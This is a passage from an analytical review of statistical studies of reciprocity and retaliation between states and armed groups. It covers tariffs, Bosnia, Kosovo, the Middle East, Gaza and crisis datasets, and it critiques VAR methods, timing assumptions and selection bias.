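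The one study that measures tariff reciprocity is weak. *The Economics of Strategic Learning in Trade Wars* (El Ouardi 2025) finds a correlation of 0.884 between American and Chinese tariffs over 67 months, and of exactly 1 for 12 months of Trump's first term, which it calls perfect synchronisation. It concludes that Trump and Xi Jinping learned to respond predictably to each other. But a same-month correlation doesn't show which country moved first, and a high one is easy to produce. If each country raises its tariffs once, in the same month, the two series correlate at exactly 1 even if one rises by 20 percentage points and the other by 2.

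### Why tariffs are an easy case

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that reciprocity supports cooperation more easily in economic than in military affairs. Crescenzi and colleagues list their four reasons: longer time horizons, more regular stakes, more reliable information about the other side's actions, and quicker feedback when it changes course. Tariffs meet these conditions unusually well. Trade continues from year to year, and governments impose tariffs openly. A tariff usually takes effect some days after it is announced, which leaves time to bargain, and either government can reverse its tariffs with another notice.

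Tariffs are also measured in percentage points, so a government can match a 34-point increase exactly, whereas one that loses a laboratory or a satellite has no obvious equivalent to take. The replying government normally names the act it is answering, so researchers do not have to infer the link. Chinese law provides for such replies, since Article 48 of the Export Control Law authorises "reciprocal measures" against countries that abuse export controls (RSIS, 2026).

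Close matching over tariffs is therefore weak evidence that the two governments would match each other elsewhere. Matching broke down in October 2025 as soon as their dispute moved to measures without a common unit. Beijing presented its rare-earth controls as a response to American restrictions, while Washington treated them as a new provocation and threatened a 100 per cent tariff the next day. Axelrod and Keohane thought that US–Soviet détente had collapsed partly for this reason, because each side believed it was the one showing restraint.

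## Regional wars with outside intervention

Among the great powers, only Moscow and Beijing regularly changed their behaviour toward each other in response to a third country. In a regional war, the third country may be bombing one side to protect the other. The side being bombed can back down, take revenge on the people the third country wants to protect, or carry on as before. Joshua Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse looked for these responses in Bosnia and Kosovo and, with two colleagues, in the Middle East.

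### Weekly data from Bosnia

The Bosnian war began in April 1992 between Serb forces and the country's Muslim-led government. NATO threatened air strikes for much of the war and carried out a few small ones, then bombed Serb forces heavily in August and September 1995. The parties signed a peace agreement that December. In *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) used machine-coded events to build weekly series of conflict and cooperation among the parties from 1992 to 1995, whereas the great-power studies mostly used monthly totals.

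A simple model of the war needs four series, for Serb forces toward Bosnia, Bosnia toward Serb forces, outside powers toward Serb forces, and Serb forces toward outside powers. In a VAR with one lag and no constant, the equation for Serb behaviour toward Bosnia is:

SB(t) = a·SB(t−1) + b·BS(t−1) + c·IS(t−1) + d·SI(t−1)

As before, the first letter is the actor and the second is the target, with I standing for the international powers that intervene from outside. An intervening government is probably most interested in c. If c is positive, Serb forces treat Bosnia worse after outside powers punish them, and if c is negative, they treat Bosnia better after punishment, which is an inverse triangular response. A negative c also means that Serb forces treat Bosnia worse after outside powers are friendly to them, so the sign of c bears on whether to contain an aggressor or accommodate it.

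Goldstein and Pevehouse found that Serb forces cooperated more with Bosnia after NATO punished them, an inverse triangular response. They also found that outside powers became more hostile to Serb forces after those forces attacked the Bosnian government.

Even if outside powers respond to Serb attacks with hostility, and the Serbs respond by treating Bosnia better, Bosnia may gain very little protection. Suppose outside powers return half of the hostility in a Serb attack, and each point of their hostility improves Serb behaviour toward Bosnia by 0.3 points (c = −0.3). An attack scored at −10 would bring −5 from outside powers, which would improve Serb behaviour toward Bosnia by 1.5 points, offsetting only 15 per cent of the original hostility.

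Serb responses to NATO threats and air strikes varied in 1994. In February, after a mortar shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market, NATO threatened air strikes and Serb forces pulled back most of their heavy guns from the city. In April, NATO carried out small air strikes near the besieged town of Gorazde, but Serb forces kept advancing. They withdrew only after NATO made a much broader threat.

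### How firm is the inverse response?

A negative c could also arise if Serb offensives ended by themselves. Suppose each offensive lasts two weeks, scores −10 in both, and then stops whatever anyone else does. Outside powers respond to each week's attacks one week later, at a rate of 0.8. Attacks therefore continue after the first week, when outside powers have not yet responded, and stop after the second, when they have. With long quiet spells between offensives, a VAR with one lag would give a c of about −0.4, even though outside pressure had no effect.

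Which outside power acted also seems to have mattered. *The Dynamics of Mass Killings* (Schneider, Bussmann and Ruhe, 2012) summarised the earlier study as finding that only NATO and the United States systematically influenced Serb behaviour, while the European Union had little effect. Serb forces may have feared NATO's aircraft and not taken European measures seriously.

But the outside powers often acted together, since NATO needed the UN's consent to strike. When two series in a regression usually move together, few weeks show one moving without the other, so the regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

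In a war this short, a few unusual weeks can also determine the statistical result, such as the last week of May 1995. On 25 May, NATO bombed an ammunition depot near the Bosnian Serb headquarters, and that evening a Serb shell killed 71 people in the town of Tuzla. Serb forces then took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage. A weekly VAR cannot count the shelling of Tuzla as a lagged response to the bombing because both happened on the same day.

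The strongest case for an inverse response is the heavy bombing at the end of the war, but it provides very little data for a VAR. The peace agreement was signed only 15 weeks after the bombing began on 30 August 1995. More weeks of data would not have isolated the bombing's effect, because Croat and Bosnian government troops were taking territory from the Serbs at the same time. The bombing may well have forced Serb leaders to negotiate, but the evidence for that comes from the history of those weeks, not from a VAR.

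### Counting victims

Net cooperation can rise while killing continues, because promises and talks count as cooperation. Schneider and colleagues therefore used a different outcome, the weekly number of civilians each side killed or injured in deliberate attacks. Over 187 weeks, their data show 21,458 Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) victims of Serb forces and 1,683 Serb victims of Bosniac forces.

Schneider and colleagues found no significant change in Serb violence in the week after a NATO attack. Their estimate implies roughly twice as many Bosniac victims as otherwise expected, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of about 60 per cent to an elevenfold rise. The result does not support an inverse response, but it cannot rule one out. It also covers only the following week, and the researchers accept that the bombing after the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995 ended the war.

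Agreements between Russia and the Serbs were the only outside action with a robust link to less Serb violence. Weeks with such an agreement had about three-quarters fewer Bosniac victims, although that estimate is not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Russia was the outside power most sympathetic to the Serbs, so this may be evidence that a friendly power had influence. Serb leaders may also have been more willing to sign agreements with Moscow when they had already decided to pause the violence.

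The study offers some evidence that offensives ended by themselves. Each Serb territorial gain was followed by about 17 per cent fewer Bosniac victims a week later. A researcher who did not account for territorial gains could credit that fall to NATO or UN actions in the meantime. Part of the fall may not be real, however, because reporters had little access to newly conquered territory and the data omit most of the violence in detention camps.

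Retaliation between Serbs and Bosniacs was mainly one-sided. Bosniac attacks on civilians rose after Serb ones, but Serb attacks did not rise after Bosniac ones. Schneider and colleagues conclude that Serb leaders had planned their campaign of ethnic cleansing in advance. A planned campaign would also be hard for outsiders to deter with moderate pressure, because each week's violence depends more on the plan than on the latest threat.

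The two Bosnian studies differ most in how they weigh the worst events. Srebrenica accounts for 6,000 victims in the casualty data, more than a quarter of all Bosniac victims. No single act scores below −10 on Goldstein's scale, so a massacre counts for more than a minor raid only if it generates more records.

### A forecast during the Kosovo war

NATO began bombing Serbia on 24 March 1999 to stop its attacks on the Albanian majority in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. In the third week of the campaign, Pevehouse and Goldstein's *Serbian Compliance or Defiance in Kosovo?* (1999) used events from January 1998 to January 1999 to forecast the bombing's effects. Few political scientists at the time published predictions about ongoing wars.

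Pevehouse and Goldstein expected to find another inverse triangular response, as with Serb forces in Bosnia and with Iraq between 1979 and 1997. Instead, they detected no change in Serbia's behaviour toward Kosovo in response to what outside powers did to Serbia, although Serbia and those powers did reciprocate each other's behaviour. They predicted that, if this pattern continued, the bombing would neither make Serbia comply nor provoke it into treating Kosovo's Albanians worse.

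Serbian treatment of the Albanians became far worse, so anyone who took the forecast to mean that Serbian behaviour would stay the same was badly misled. An opinion article, Common Dreams (2013), cites a *New York Times* report of 5 April that 350,000 of Kosovo's 1.8 million Albanians, nearly a fifth, had left in the 12 days since the bombing began. They had left before the forecast was finished.

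It is less clear that the bombing caused the change. Serbian leaders may have planned the expulsions before NATO attacked, in which case the violence would have risen anyway. International monitors had also left Kosovo just before the bombing, which removed witnesses. And once NATO was attacking, Serbia had less to lose by going further. If this explains the increase, the bombing was a cause even though revenge played no part. Because the forecast was about the effect of bombing, testing it properly would require knowing what Serbia would have done without it.

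The prediction that Serbia would not comply was less accurate. After 78 days of bombing, Yugoslav president Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's demands and Serb forces began to leave Kosovo. RAND's *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, which draws partly on testimony from Milosevic and other senior officials, judged the cumulative effect of air power the most decisive reason, though Russia's endorsement of NATO's terms also mattered. Allen and Vincent (2011), in *Bombing to Bargain?*, found that mediation and the intensity and duration of the bombing were important predictors of the Serbian government's behaviour.

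There are three likely reasons the model missed this. First, the data ended two months before the first strike, so they included no bombing. The closest event in the sample was NATO's threat of October 1998, after which Milosevic agreed to withdraw some forces and admit monitors, and one such episode could easily disappear in an average over a year. Second, the concession to the bombing took 11 weeks, while a weekly VAR with a few lags captures responses within a month or so. Third, a linear model assumes that ten weeks of bombing have ten times the effect of one week, while RAND describes Serbian interest in ending the war growing as attacks on infrastructure intensified.

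A forecaster who relied on the finding that Serbia and the outside powers reciprocated would also have been misled. The finding implies that Serbia would answer NATO's hostility with more hostility, and for most of the campaign it did, but it gave in while the bombing was at its heaviest. A response coefficient estimated from threats and diplomatic disputes did not predict that reversal.

### Reciprocity in the Middle East

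Bosnia and Kosovo could each be exceptional, but Goldstein and colleagues studied a wider set of conflicts, fitting VARs to 12 Middle Eastern dyads separately for 1979–90 and 1991–95. Nearly all the dyads in sustained conflict showed bilateral reciprocity in both periods, as did a majority of the others. The few significant responses to American actions involved important cases, Iraq's behaviour toward its neighbours and relations between Israel and the Palestinians.

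Iraq responded inversely, becoming more cooperative toward its neighbours after American hostility. Pevehouse and Goldstein used Iraq and Bosnia as precedents for their Kosovo forecast. In both cases, a government faced a far stronger outside power. That was also true in Kosovo before the bombing, so a gap in power is not enough to produce the inverse response. It may also matter how much the target values what it is asked to give up. In Kosovo, Serbia's leaders were fighting over a province of their own state, while in Bosnia they were supporting allies across a border.

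Neither bilateral reciprocity nor a response to the United States predicted whether a dyad would become more cooperative in the long run. This makes sense because a response coefficient describes how two states react to departures from their usual relationship, whether that relationship is good or bad. Suppose two states each have an inertia of 0.5 and a response coefficient of 0.3. If the constant in both equations is −1, they settle at −5 toward each other, a hostile relationship. If it is +1, they settle at +5, a friendly one. The difference comes from the constant, since they reciprocate equally in both cases.

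Goldstein and colleagues concluded that at least one of the two kinds of response appeared to be "necessary, but not sufficient" for cooperation to increase. Necessary means that no dyad became more cooperative in the long run without reciprocity or a response to the United States. Not sufficient means that some dyads had one or both and still did not improve. With invented numbers for 12 dyads, the pattern would look like this:

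| | Cooperation increased | Cooperation did not increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity, response to the US, or both | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |

In the example, no dyad improved without a response, which makes a response necessary for improvement. Six dyads had a response but did not improve, so it is not sufficient. The evidence for necessity is weak, however, when almost every dyad has a response. If the four improving dyads were drawn at random from the 12, they would include neither of the two dyads without a response 42 per cent of the time. Reciprocity was also widespread in the study itself, so chance could explain much of its apparent necessity. The finding is also of little use to a forecaster. In the example, learning that a dyad has a response raises the chance of improvement only from 33 to 40 per cent.

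The idea is still plausible. If neither government reacts to the other or to an outside power, concessions and outside pressure are unlikely to change their relationship. Others have some influence over a government that does react, and they can use it well or badly.

### Pressure on the stronger side

Outside powers also send mediators, who may threaten one side while they talk to both. In *Analyzing the dynamics of international mediation processes*, Schrodt, Gerner and colleagues (2001) tested which combination of pressure and cooperation reduced violence in four conflicts: Israel with Lebanon and with the Palestinians from 1979 to 1999, and Serbia with Croatia and with Bosnia from 1991 to 1999. Violence generally fell when mediators put pressure on the stronger side and cooperated with the weaker one. How mediation affected violence over time also varied substantially by mediator.

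The researchers studied each conflict separately because pooling conflicts can reverse the apparent effect of mediation. They illustrated this with 45 artificial cases, of which 15 had low mediation and low violence, 15 had high levels of both, and 15 had neither. Within each of the first two groups, violence fell by 0.75 units for each additional unit of mediation. But in a single regression on all 45 cases, it rose by 0.33 units. Mediation looked harmful because there was more of it in the worst conflicts. The same problem affects estimates of the effect of outside force, since NATO also intervened when the violence was worst.

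The finding about pressure on the stronger side fits the inverse response in Bosnia, where outside powers punished the Serbs and supported the government. The two results are only partly independent, because the Bosnian war is one of the four conflicts. Mediators may also press the stronger side when it already looks ready to settle, so violence could have fallen without the pressure. Schrodt and colleagues also tried to predict when parties would accept mediation, reach an agreement and keep to it. Those results were more ambiguous, and some were unreliable because there were so few cases.

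## Daily violence and delayed retaliation

Weekly data on Bosnia could not show that a Serb shelling followed a NATO air strike earlier the same day. Researchers have much denser records of the fighting between Israelis and Palestinians, in Iraq after 2003, and between governments and the Islamic State (ISIS). None of these conflicts is between two states, and armed groups often lack a single leadership that decides how to respond, so how strongly they retaliate may tell us little about how strongly governments do. But these conflicts produce enough dated attacks to test how the timing of retaliation affects estimates of reciprocity, and timing affects estimates for governments too.

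### Did the Palestinians retaliate?

More than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis died in the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, between September 2000 and January 2005. In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) fitted a vector autoregression with 14 daily lags to deaths on each side. Israeli deaths helped to predict later Palestinian deaths, but the reverse link was not statistically detectable (p = 0.23, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong 23 per cent of the time). They concluded that only Israel retaliated predictably, so there was no two-sided cycle.

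The contrast was weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the long run, one Israeli death raised Palestinian deaths by 2.19 (standard error 1.15), while one Palestinian death raised Israeli deaths by 0.25 (standard error 0.15). The first estimate is almost nine times the second, but the two estimates are 1.9 and 1.7 times their standard errors, so the evidence for each is about equally strong.

Deaths are also a poor measure of Palestinian retaliation because they leave out attacks that kill no one, such as when a bomber is stopped at a checkpoint or a rocket lands in a field. *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher 2010) added the firing of Qassam rockets from Gaza and extended the data to at least the end of 2007. After Israel killed Palestinians, rocket fire rose and Palestinians became more likely to kill any Israelis, but the number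 they killed did not rise. The lag lengths were 5 days for Palestinian deaths, 4 for Israeli deaths and 22 for rockets, so a model that allowed only a few days for every kind of reply could have missed much of the rocket fire.

Golan and Rosenblatt (2011), in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, objected that the distribution of the data might have changed over time, that the results depended on the choice of lags, and that the errors were far from normally distributed. The first objection matters because a change in the level of violence can look like reciprocity. During the Intifada, 81 per cent of days passed without an Israeli death, compared with 96 per cent of days from its end to December 2007. In their *Reply to Golan et al* (2011), Haushofer and colleagues answered that such changes did not affect their conclusions.

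Days without deaths are a problem for any linear model. Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada* (2017), reanalyzed Jaeger and Paserman's data with models that allow for both days without violence, such as days of truce, and days when violence killed nobody. With the same 14 lags, one such model lowered the p-value for Palestinian retaliation from 0.23 to 0.011. Another gave p-values of 0.081 for the Palestinians and 0.16 for the Israelis, whose retaliation nobody disputes, so that model may be bad at detecting responses.

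Some of Asali and colleagues' other evidence is less convincing. They found Palestinian retaliation in a linear model after dropping the lags with t-statistics below 1. But if 14 uncorrelated lags had no effect, four or five would typically survive this screening by luck, and a joint test of the survivors would give a false positive about half the time. In their simulations, Jaeger and Paserman's test gives a false positive for a Palestinian response 10.6 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5. Asali and colleagues think this explains the original negative result, but a test that finds responses too easily should make a failure to find one more convincing. Their better argument is that the 14 coefficients for Palestinian retaliation have a clearly positive sum (p = 0.005), even though a test of whether any of them differs from zero is inconclusive.

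They also estimated how many people each side eventually kills for each death it suffers, assuming the other side does not answer the reprisals. The figure was 1.28 for Israel and 0.086 for the Palestinians. The difference reflects ability as well as willingness, because Israel restricted Palestinians' movement and foiled many attacks.

If both sides keep answering reprisals, the figures rise to 1.45 and 0.15. Asali and colleagues infer that self-restraint would reduce the number of Israeli victims by 43 per cent and Palestinian victims by 11 per cent. This estimate assumes that neither side would attack more often once it no longer expected retaliation, although retaliation is meant to deter such attacks.

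Asali and colleagues go further and call the link causal because the errors in their equations are uncorrelated over time. But least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the lagged variables in the equation. If the equation mistook a common shock for retaliation, the errors would therefore show little sign of it.

### When the delay varies

A daily VAR assumes that each reply follows a fixed pattern of delays. Suppose instead that side A attacks at random, and side B always returns exactly what it received, after either one day or three days with equal chance. The true response coefficient is 1. A regression of B's violence on A's attacks one, two and three days earlier gives coefficients of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. After an attack worth 10, that means:

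| Days after the attack | B's reply if it waits one day | B's reply if it waits three days | Reply the regression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The regression predicts the correct total, but B never retaliates twice at half strength. If B does not retaliate on the first day, it is certain to retaliate with 10 on the third, yet the regression still predicts 5. A researcher who included only one lag would conclude that B returns half of what it receives.

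Including B's own past violence, as a VAR does, creates another error. B's violence two days earlier would get a negative coefficient, because if B has already replied to an attack after one day, it won't reply to it again after three. B would therefore appear to calm down after its own attacks, even though they don't influence its behavior.

Adding up several attacks in a day can even reverse the sign of the estimated response. Suppose B answers each attack the next day with 5 minus a tenth of the attack's size, so bigger attacks bring slightly milder replies. If every attack has size 10, every reply has size 4. One attack in a day then brings a total reply of 4, and three attacks bring 12. The daily totals give a response coefficient of 0.4, because 20 more points of attack bring 8 more points of reply, but the true coefficient is −0.1. Klinenberg and colleagues produced the same kind of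 reversal in simulated data.

In other simulations, they made each side respond only to the other's last action and varied the average wait before a reply. When the average wait was a day or less, the responses estimated with the VAR faded within about four days. When it was a week, the estimated responses lasted for the full three weeks studied, so a single reply with an uncertain date looked like a long campaign.

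Klinenberg and colleagues then studied Gaza, where United Nations reports record the time of attacks to within five minutes. A daily VAR for 2007 to 2017 suggests that Israel inflicts more damage than usual for nearly 30 days after a Gazan attack. In the reports themselves, however, violence stopped within the day about half the time and was followed by at least a day of calm, and 99 per cent of violent episodes lasted less than 30 days.

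To find the cause, they simulated daily data in which each side again responded only to the other's last action, using the waiting times and durations in the Gaza records. The long Israeli response reappeared. But it almost vanished when they used only actions that fit within a day, even though the waiting times still varied. The long response came mainly from actions that lasted several days, such as rocket barrages and incursions, because a daily VAR treats each day of a barrage as a new event that the previous day helps to predict.

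An April 2025 version of the paper gave irregular waits before retaliation as the explanation. The February 2026 revision finds little evidence for that in Gaza, where each side can usually hit back within hours. Irregular waits may matter more for governments, which often have to move forces or consult allies first.

### Counting actions instead of days

Klinenberg and colleagues recommend analysing a conflict move by move, like a game of chess, however much time passes between moves. For Gaza, they count a run of attacks by one side as a single action if the other side does not interrupt it and no more than 48 hours pass between attacks. This turns eleven years of reports into about 5,900 alternating actions. They measure each action by the casualties one would expect from the weapons used, with an injury counting as 0.8 of a death. The estimated responses are:

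Israel's next action = 0.191 + 0.634 × damage just suffered

Gaza's next action = 0.034 + 0.003 × damage just suffered

If a Gazan attack has an expected damage of 5, Israel replies with an action whose expected damage is 0.191 + (0.634 × 5) = 3.36. The expected damage of Gaza's next action is only 0.04 and that of Israel's is 0.22, close to their usual levels of about 0.035 and 0.21. The exchange dies down because the product of the two response coefficients is far below 1, but both sides go on attacking at a low level whatever damage they have just suffered. An average Gazan action has an expected damage of about 0.03, so the response to damage accounts for only about a tenth of the expected damage of an average Israeli action.

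Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) describe the same pattern in *Deterrence Through Response Curves*. They count 1,266 episodes from 2007 to 2018, most lasting a day or two, with an average lull of eight days between them. In *Mostly Deterred*, Abrahams, Berman and colleagues (2019) had already used such short episodes to argue that retaliation does not perpetuate the conflict. Haushofer and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that Israeli military action leads to escalation. But both sides can retaliate without escalation as long as each round is weaker than the last.

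Even with these data, it is unclear whether the Palestinian side retaliates harder when it suffers more. One analysis gives a coefficient of 0.003 for Gaza, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Berman and colleagues modelled whether a side responds separately from how hard it responds, and found that both sides' responses rose with the damage they had suffered. The first analysis could miss a response if greater damage mainly makes a side more likely to fire at all.

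Silence is hard to classify in this method because a side that has not replied may be waiting or may have decided not to respond. Klinenberg and colleagues assume that both sides can respond within two days, so for every 48 hours of calm they add one action with no damage for each side. These added actions make up 36 per cent of Gazan actions and 30 per cent of Israeli ones. About a third of the observations therefore come from this rule rather than from the UN's reports of attacks.

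If the time limit is too short, delayed retaliation looks unprovoked. In the A and B example, the 48-hour rule would record each three-day reply as a decision by B not to respond, followed by a new attack. If the limit is too long, real decisions not to respond disappear from the data. If the true response coefficient is 0.5 and a researcher deletes one round in which both sides chose to do nothing, B's next action appears to answer an attack three moves earlier, and the estimated coefficient for such cases is 0.5³ = 0.125. In the April 2025 simulations, a rule that identified waiting correctly 90 per cent of the time still gave a coefficient that was too low.

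A time limit that suits Gaza could be far too short for a government's retaliation. In January 2024 a drone attack in Jordan killed three American soldiers, and President Biden promised to respond at a time of his choosing. The United States moved forces to the region and launched strikes five days after the attack. Under the 48-hour rule, those strikes would count as unprovoked. Public promises like Biden's help researchers link an attack to its reply, but they still need to check whether their results hold under several time limits.

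Even a well-measured pattern may not last. Berman and colleagues found that response patterns in Gaza were fairly stable for a decade, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked on a larger scale than anything in their data. They suggest that Hamas's leaders had concealed a change in how they weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a large attack. A researcher following the low-level exchanges would have had little warning.

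Their finding on missile defence also changed between versions. The April 2024 draft found that Israel's Iron Dome system did not change Gazan responses, while a later version from the same year found that it made them less aggressive.

### Local retaliation in Iraq and threats against ISIS

*Space-Time Granger Analysis of the War in Iraq*, by Linke, Witmer and O'Loughlin, used American military logs for 2004 to 2009 that WikiLeaks published. It divided the country into squares about 10 kilometres across, or about 1 kilometre in Baghdad, and grouped attacks into three-day periods. It tested whether attacks by coalition and Iraqi government forces predicted later insurgent attacks in the same or neighbouring squares, and vice versa.

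Both sides retaliated, but the strength of their retaliation and its distance from the original event varied with the local ethnic majority, whether the area was urban or rural, and, in Sunni areas, income. National totals would obscure these differences because the logs contain 45,311 insurgent-initiated events in Baghdad alone, enough to hide an exchange in a small town. The logs omit top-secret operations, so some insurgent retaliation may appear unprovoked.

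ISIS is a different test because much of the hostility it received was verbal. In *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians*, Iliev, Bet Younadam and Kinne (2024) fitted a Bayesian VAR to daily ICEWS data from January 2014 to April 2020. ISIS attacked civilians more often after unexpected increases in threats, demands and condemnations by foreign governments. The effect peaked after two days and lasted about two more weeks. At the peak, 3.14 verbal acts led to one additional attack on civilians, compared with 9.98 military acts. They found similar results for Al-Qaeda in Iraq and Boko Haram. They think ISIS used violence to show it was stronger than governments' words implied.

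Another possibility is that governments condemned the first attacks of a campaign that ISIS had already planned. Later attacks in the same campaign would then look like retaliation for the condemnations. The model controls for earlier attacks, and versions that gave priority to governments' reactions fitted the data less well. But daily counts of past attacks do not show how many more ISIS had planned. Campaigns lasting several days could also have made the estimated response look longer than it was, as they did in the Gaza simulations.

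## Crises and military disputes

The time series in the earlier sections include quiet weeks as well as violent ones, while studies of disputes and crises start from a list of serious episodes and look at what the target did next. Correlates of War's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* is the standard list of disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project lists crises, in which a government sees a threat to its basic values, has limited time to respond and faces a higher risk of fighting. These episodes resemble a missile strike more than an ordinary week of diplomacy does, so they are better precedents for a serious attack. But neither list includes attacks that governments considered and dropped.

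### Bargaining in a crisis

Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, used event data to follow six pairs of states through three successive crises each, and found that they bargained more coercively after a crisis that had ended in failure. His explanation is that leaders judge a strategy by how the last crisis turned out and take failure as a sign that they showed too little resolve. If so, an average over past crises will understate how harshly a state that lost the last one will act in the next. But the study covers only 12 steps from one crisis to the next, and a quarrel that was getting worse for other reasons could have produced both the failure and the harsher bargaining.

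Leng's later book covers 40 crises between 1816 and 1980. He divided them into influence attempts, in which one state makes a demand and backs it with a threat, a promise or both, and recorded how the other state responded. The book's chapter *Reciprocating Influence Strategies* (Leng 1993) reports marked reciprocity in responses to both coercion and accommodation. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, states returned coercion more strongly than cooperation.

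Secrecy may explain part of that difference. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and both governments kept the promise secret. Someone coding the crisis from the public record of the time would have missed the largest American concession.

Leng also classified each state's overall strategy. A bullying state, in his sense, answers refusal with increasingly severe threats, whereas other authors use "bullying" to mean an inverse response. A reciprocating state returns both threats and concessions in kind. Reciprocating strategies had the best record of ending crises successfully and peacefully. Earlier work on 20 serious disputes of the twentieth century had similarly found that reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bullying opponent.

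*Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng 1993) links success to showing resolve before offering any concession, combining carrots with sticks, and stating intentions openly. Osgood's GRIT strategy, by contrast, opens with concessions.

The strategy itself may not have produced the good results, for two reasons. The states most likely to reciprocate were democracies that were defending the status quo or had just changed it in their favour. They already held what the other side wanted, so a peaceful stalemate suited them. A state's strategy also depends on how its opponent behaves. If the opponent gives in early, a state that planned to bully it never has to make its harsher threats, so a coder could easily classify that state as reciprocating.

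### How often targets respond with force

In roughly half of militarised interstate disputes, the target threatens, displays or uses force of its own. The data set's term for these disputes is "reciprocated", whatever the size of the response. The term covers both putting troops on alert after a bombing and invading a country after a border violation. The rate therefore does not measure whether responses are proportionate, although states do sometimes overreact, as Mobley (2015) discusses in *Revenge, Proportionality, and International Relations*.

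More strangely, the coding rules can make whether a dispute counts as reciprocated depend on whether coders know who started the fight. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, describe a state that ambushes another and meets deadly resistance. If coders know who started the fight, they record an attack by the first state and no military action by the second, so the dispute is unreciprocated. If they cannot tell, they record a clash, which involves both sides and counts as reciprocated.

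Data on single events can reverse the second result. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2023) attributes each clash or battle to the country with the lower code number. In the La Plata War of 1851–52 between Brazil (code 140) and Argentina (code 160), the events are six battles and three other acts, all attributed to Brazil. A reciprocity variable built from these events would therefore show that Argentina never responded.

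*Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* made major corrections to 34 per cent of the original data, including some to the reciprocation variable. Gibler and Miller later dropped that variable. The figure of one half therefore roughly indicates how often targets take separate military action, but it is a poor guide to how often they fight back.

### When targets hold back

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Hensel and Diehl (1994) examined disputes involving Latin American states since 1816 to find out when targets respond without military means. Targets were less likely to respond militarily when the issue was not very important, when their opponent had not used force, and when they were much weaker than their opponent. They were more likely to respond militarily if they had done so against the same opponent before, regardless of the outcome. This looks more like inertia than the learning from failure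 that Leng found. Both findings can be right, because Hensel and Diehl studied whether a state responded militarily, while Leng studied how coercively it bargained.

A military response made defeat slightly less likely. But targets that did not respond militarily were less likely to face the same opponent again, and if they did, it was after a longer interval. Restraint may have helped to calm the relationship. Targets may also have held back mainly over minor issues, which were less likely to lead to another confrontation anyway.

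Later evidence on stakes seems to point the other way. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They coded the act that triggered each crisis, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response as violent or non-violent. States were more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes were low. They argue that both sides can risk hitting back if neither expects a major war. In 36 of the crises, the states involved saw little threat, yet all three moves were violent.

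Beardsley and colleagues rightly call this finding speculative. They had expected the opposite, and the data supported only 5 of their 18 hypotheses. They also measured stakes by how grave a threat the opponent faced, whereas Hensel and Diehl used the importance of the disputed issue. A target could care deeply about an issue and still retaliate more readily because its attacker had little to lose.

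The way crises get onto the list could also produce this result. Suppose that targets respond violently to 20 of 100 low-stakes attacks and to 60 of 100 high-stakes attacks. Every high-stakes attack is listed as a crisis. The 20 low-stakes attacks that met a violent response are listed too, but only 10 of the other 80 cause enough alarm to be included. Among the listed crises, the rate of violent response is then 67 per cent (20 of 30) when stakes are low and 60 per cent when they are high, although targets are three times as likely to respond violently when stakes are high.

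### The attacks that never happened

States also choose whom to attack, so the crises that occur are a selected group of cases. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, tested a model of crisis bargaining on cases of immediate deterrence, in which a state tries to stop a specific threatened attack. Beardsley and colleagues cite the paper for the point that a challenger takes the defender's known strengths into account before it starts a crisis.

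Suppose 100 potential targets would retaliate against 90 per cent of attacks and another 100 would retaliate against 30 per cent. Attackers know this, so they strike 10 states in the first group and 50 in the second. The targets retaliate against 24 of the 60 attacks (9 in the first group and 15 in the second), a rate of 40 per cent. If the attackers had chosen targets at random, the rate would have been 60 per cent. The observed rate is also less than half the 90 per cent that an attacker would face from a state in the first group.

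The bias can also be in the opposite direction, making retaliation more common in the record than it would be after a typical attack. A government that attacks despite expecting retaliation must care a great deal about the issue, and its target may care just as much.

Selection also affects comparisons between targets. Hensel and Diehl found that targets much weaker than their attackers respond militarily less often, but the true effect of weakness may be larger. If attackers choose strong targets mainly when they have private reasons to expect no response, the strong states in the data will respond less often than strong states in general would.

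Adding more disputes does not solve this problem. Statistical models of all country pairs include pairs that never fought, which helps to estimate who attacks whom, but the data still contain no responses to attacks that nobody has tried. There are few strikes on nuclear facilities to study for the same reason.

### Coding the moves inside a crisis

A record of three moves may be too short to show who responded to whom in a crisis. In the Gulf of Sidra in 1981, the US Navy held manoeuvres in waters that Libya claimed, Libya put its forces on alert, and American fighters shot down two Libyan jets. Beardsley and colleagues treat the alert as a non-violent Libyan response and the shootdown as a violent American one. But by the American account, a Libyan pilot had fired first.

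A more detailed data set, ICBe, is meant to preserve such sequences. Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024) complain in *Introducing ICBe* that the dispute data reduce the Cuban missile crisis to a blockade, a show of force and a stalemate. ICBe divides 471 crises from 1918 to 2017 into 18,783 events, about 40 per crisis. Typically, two experts and two novices read each crisis narrative from the ICB project sentence by sentence. They recorded who was involved, whether each event was a thought, a statement or an action, and whether it made the crisis more or less hostile.

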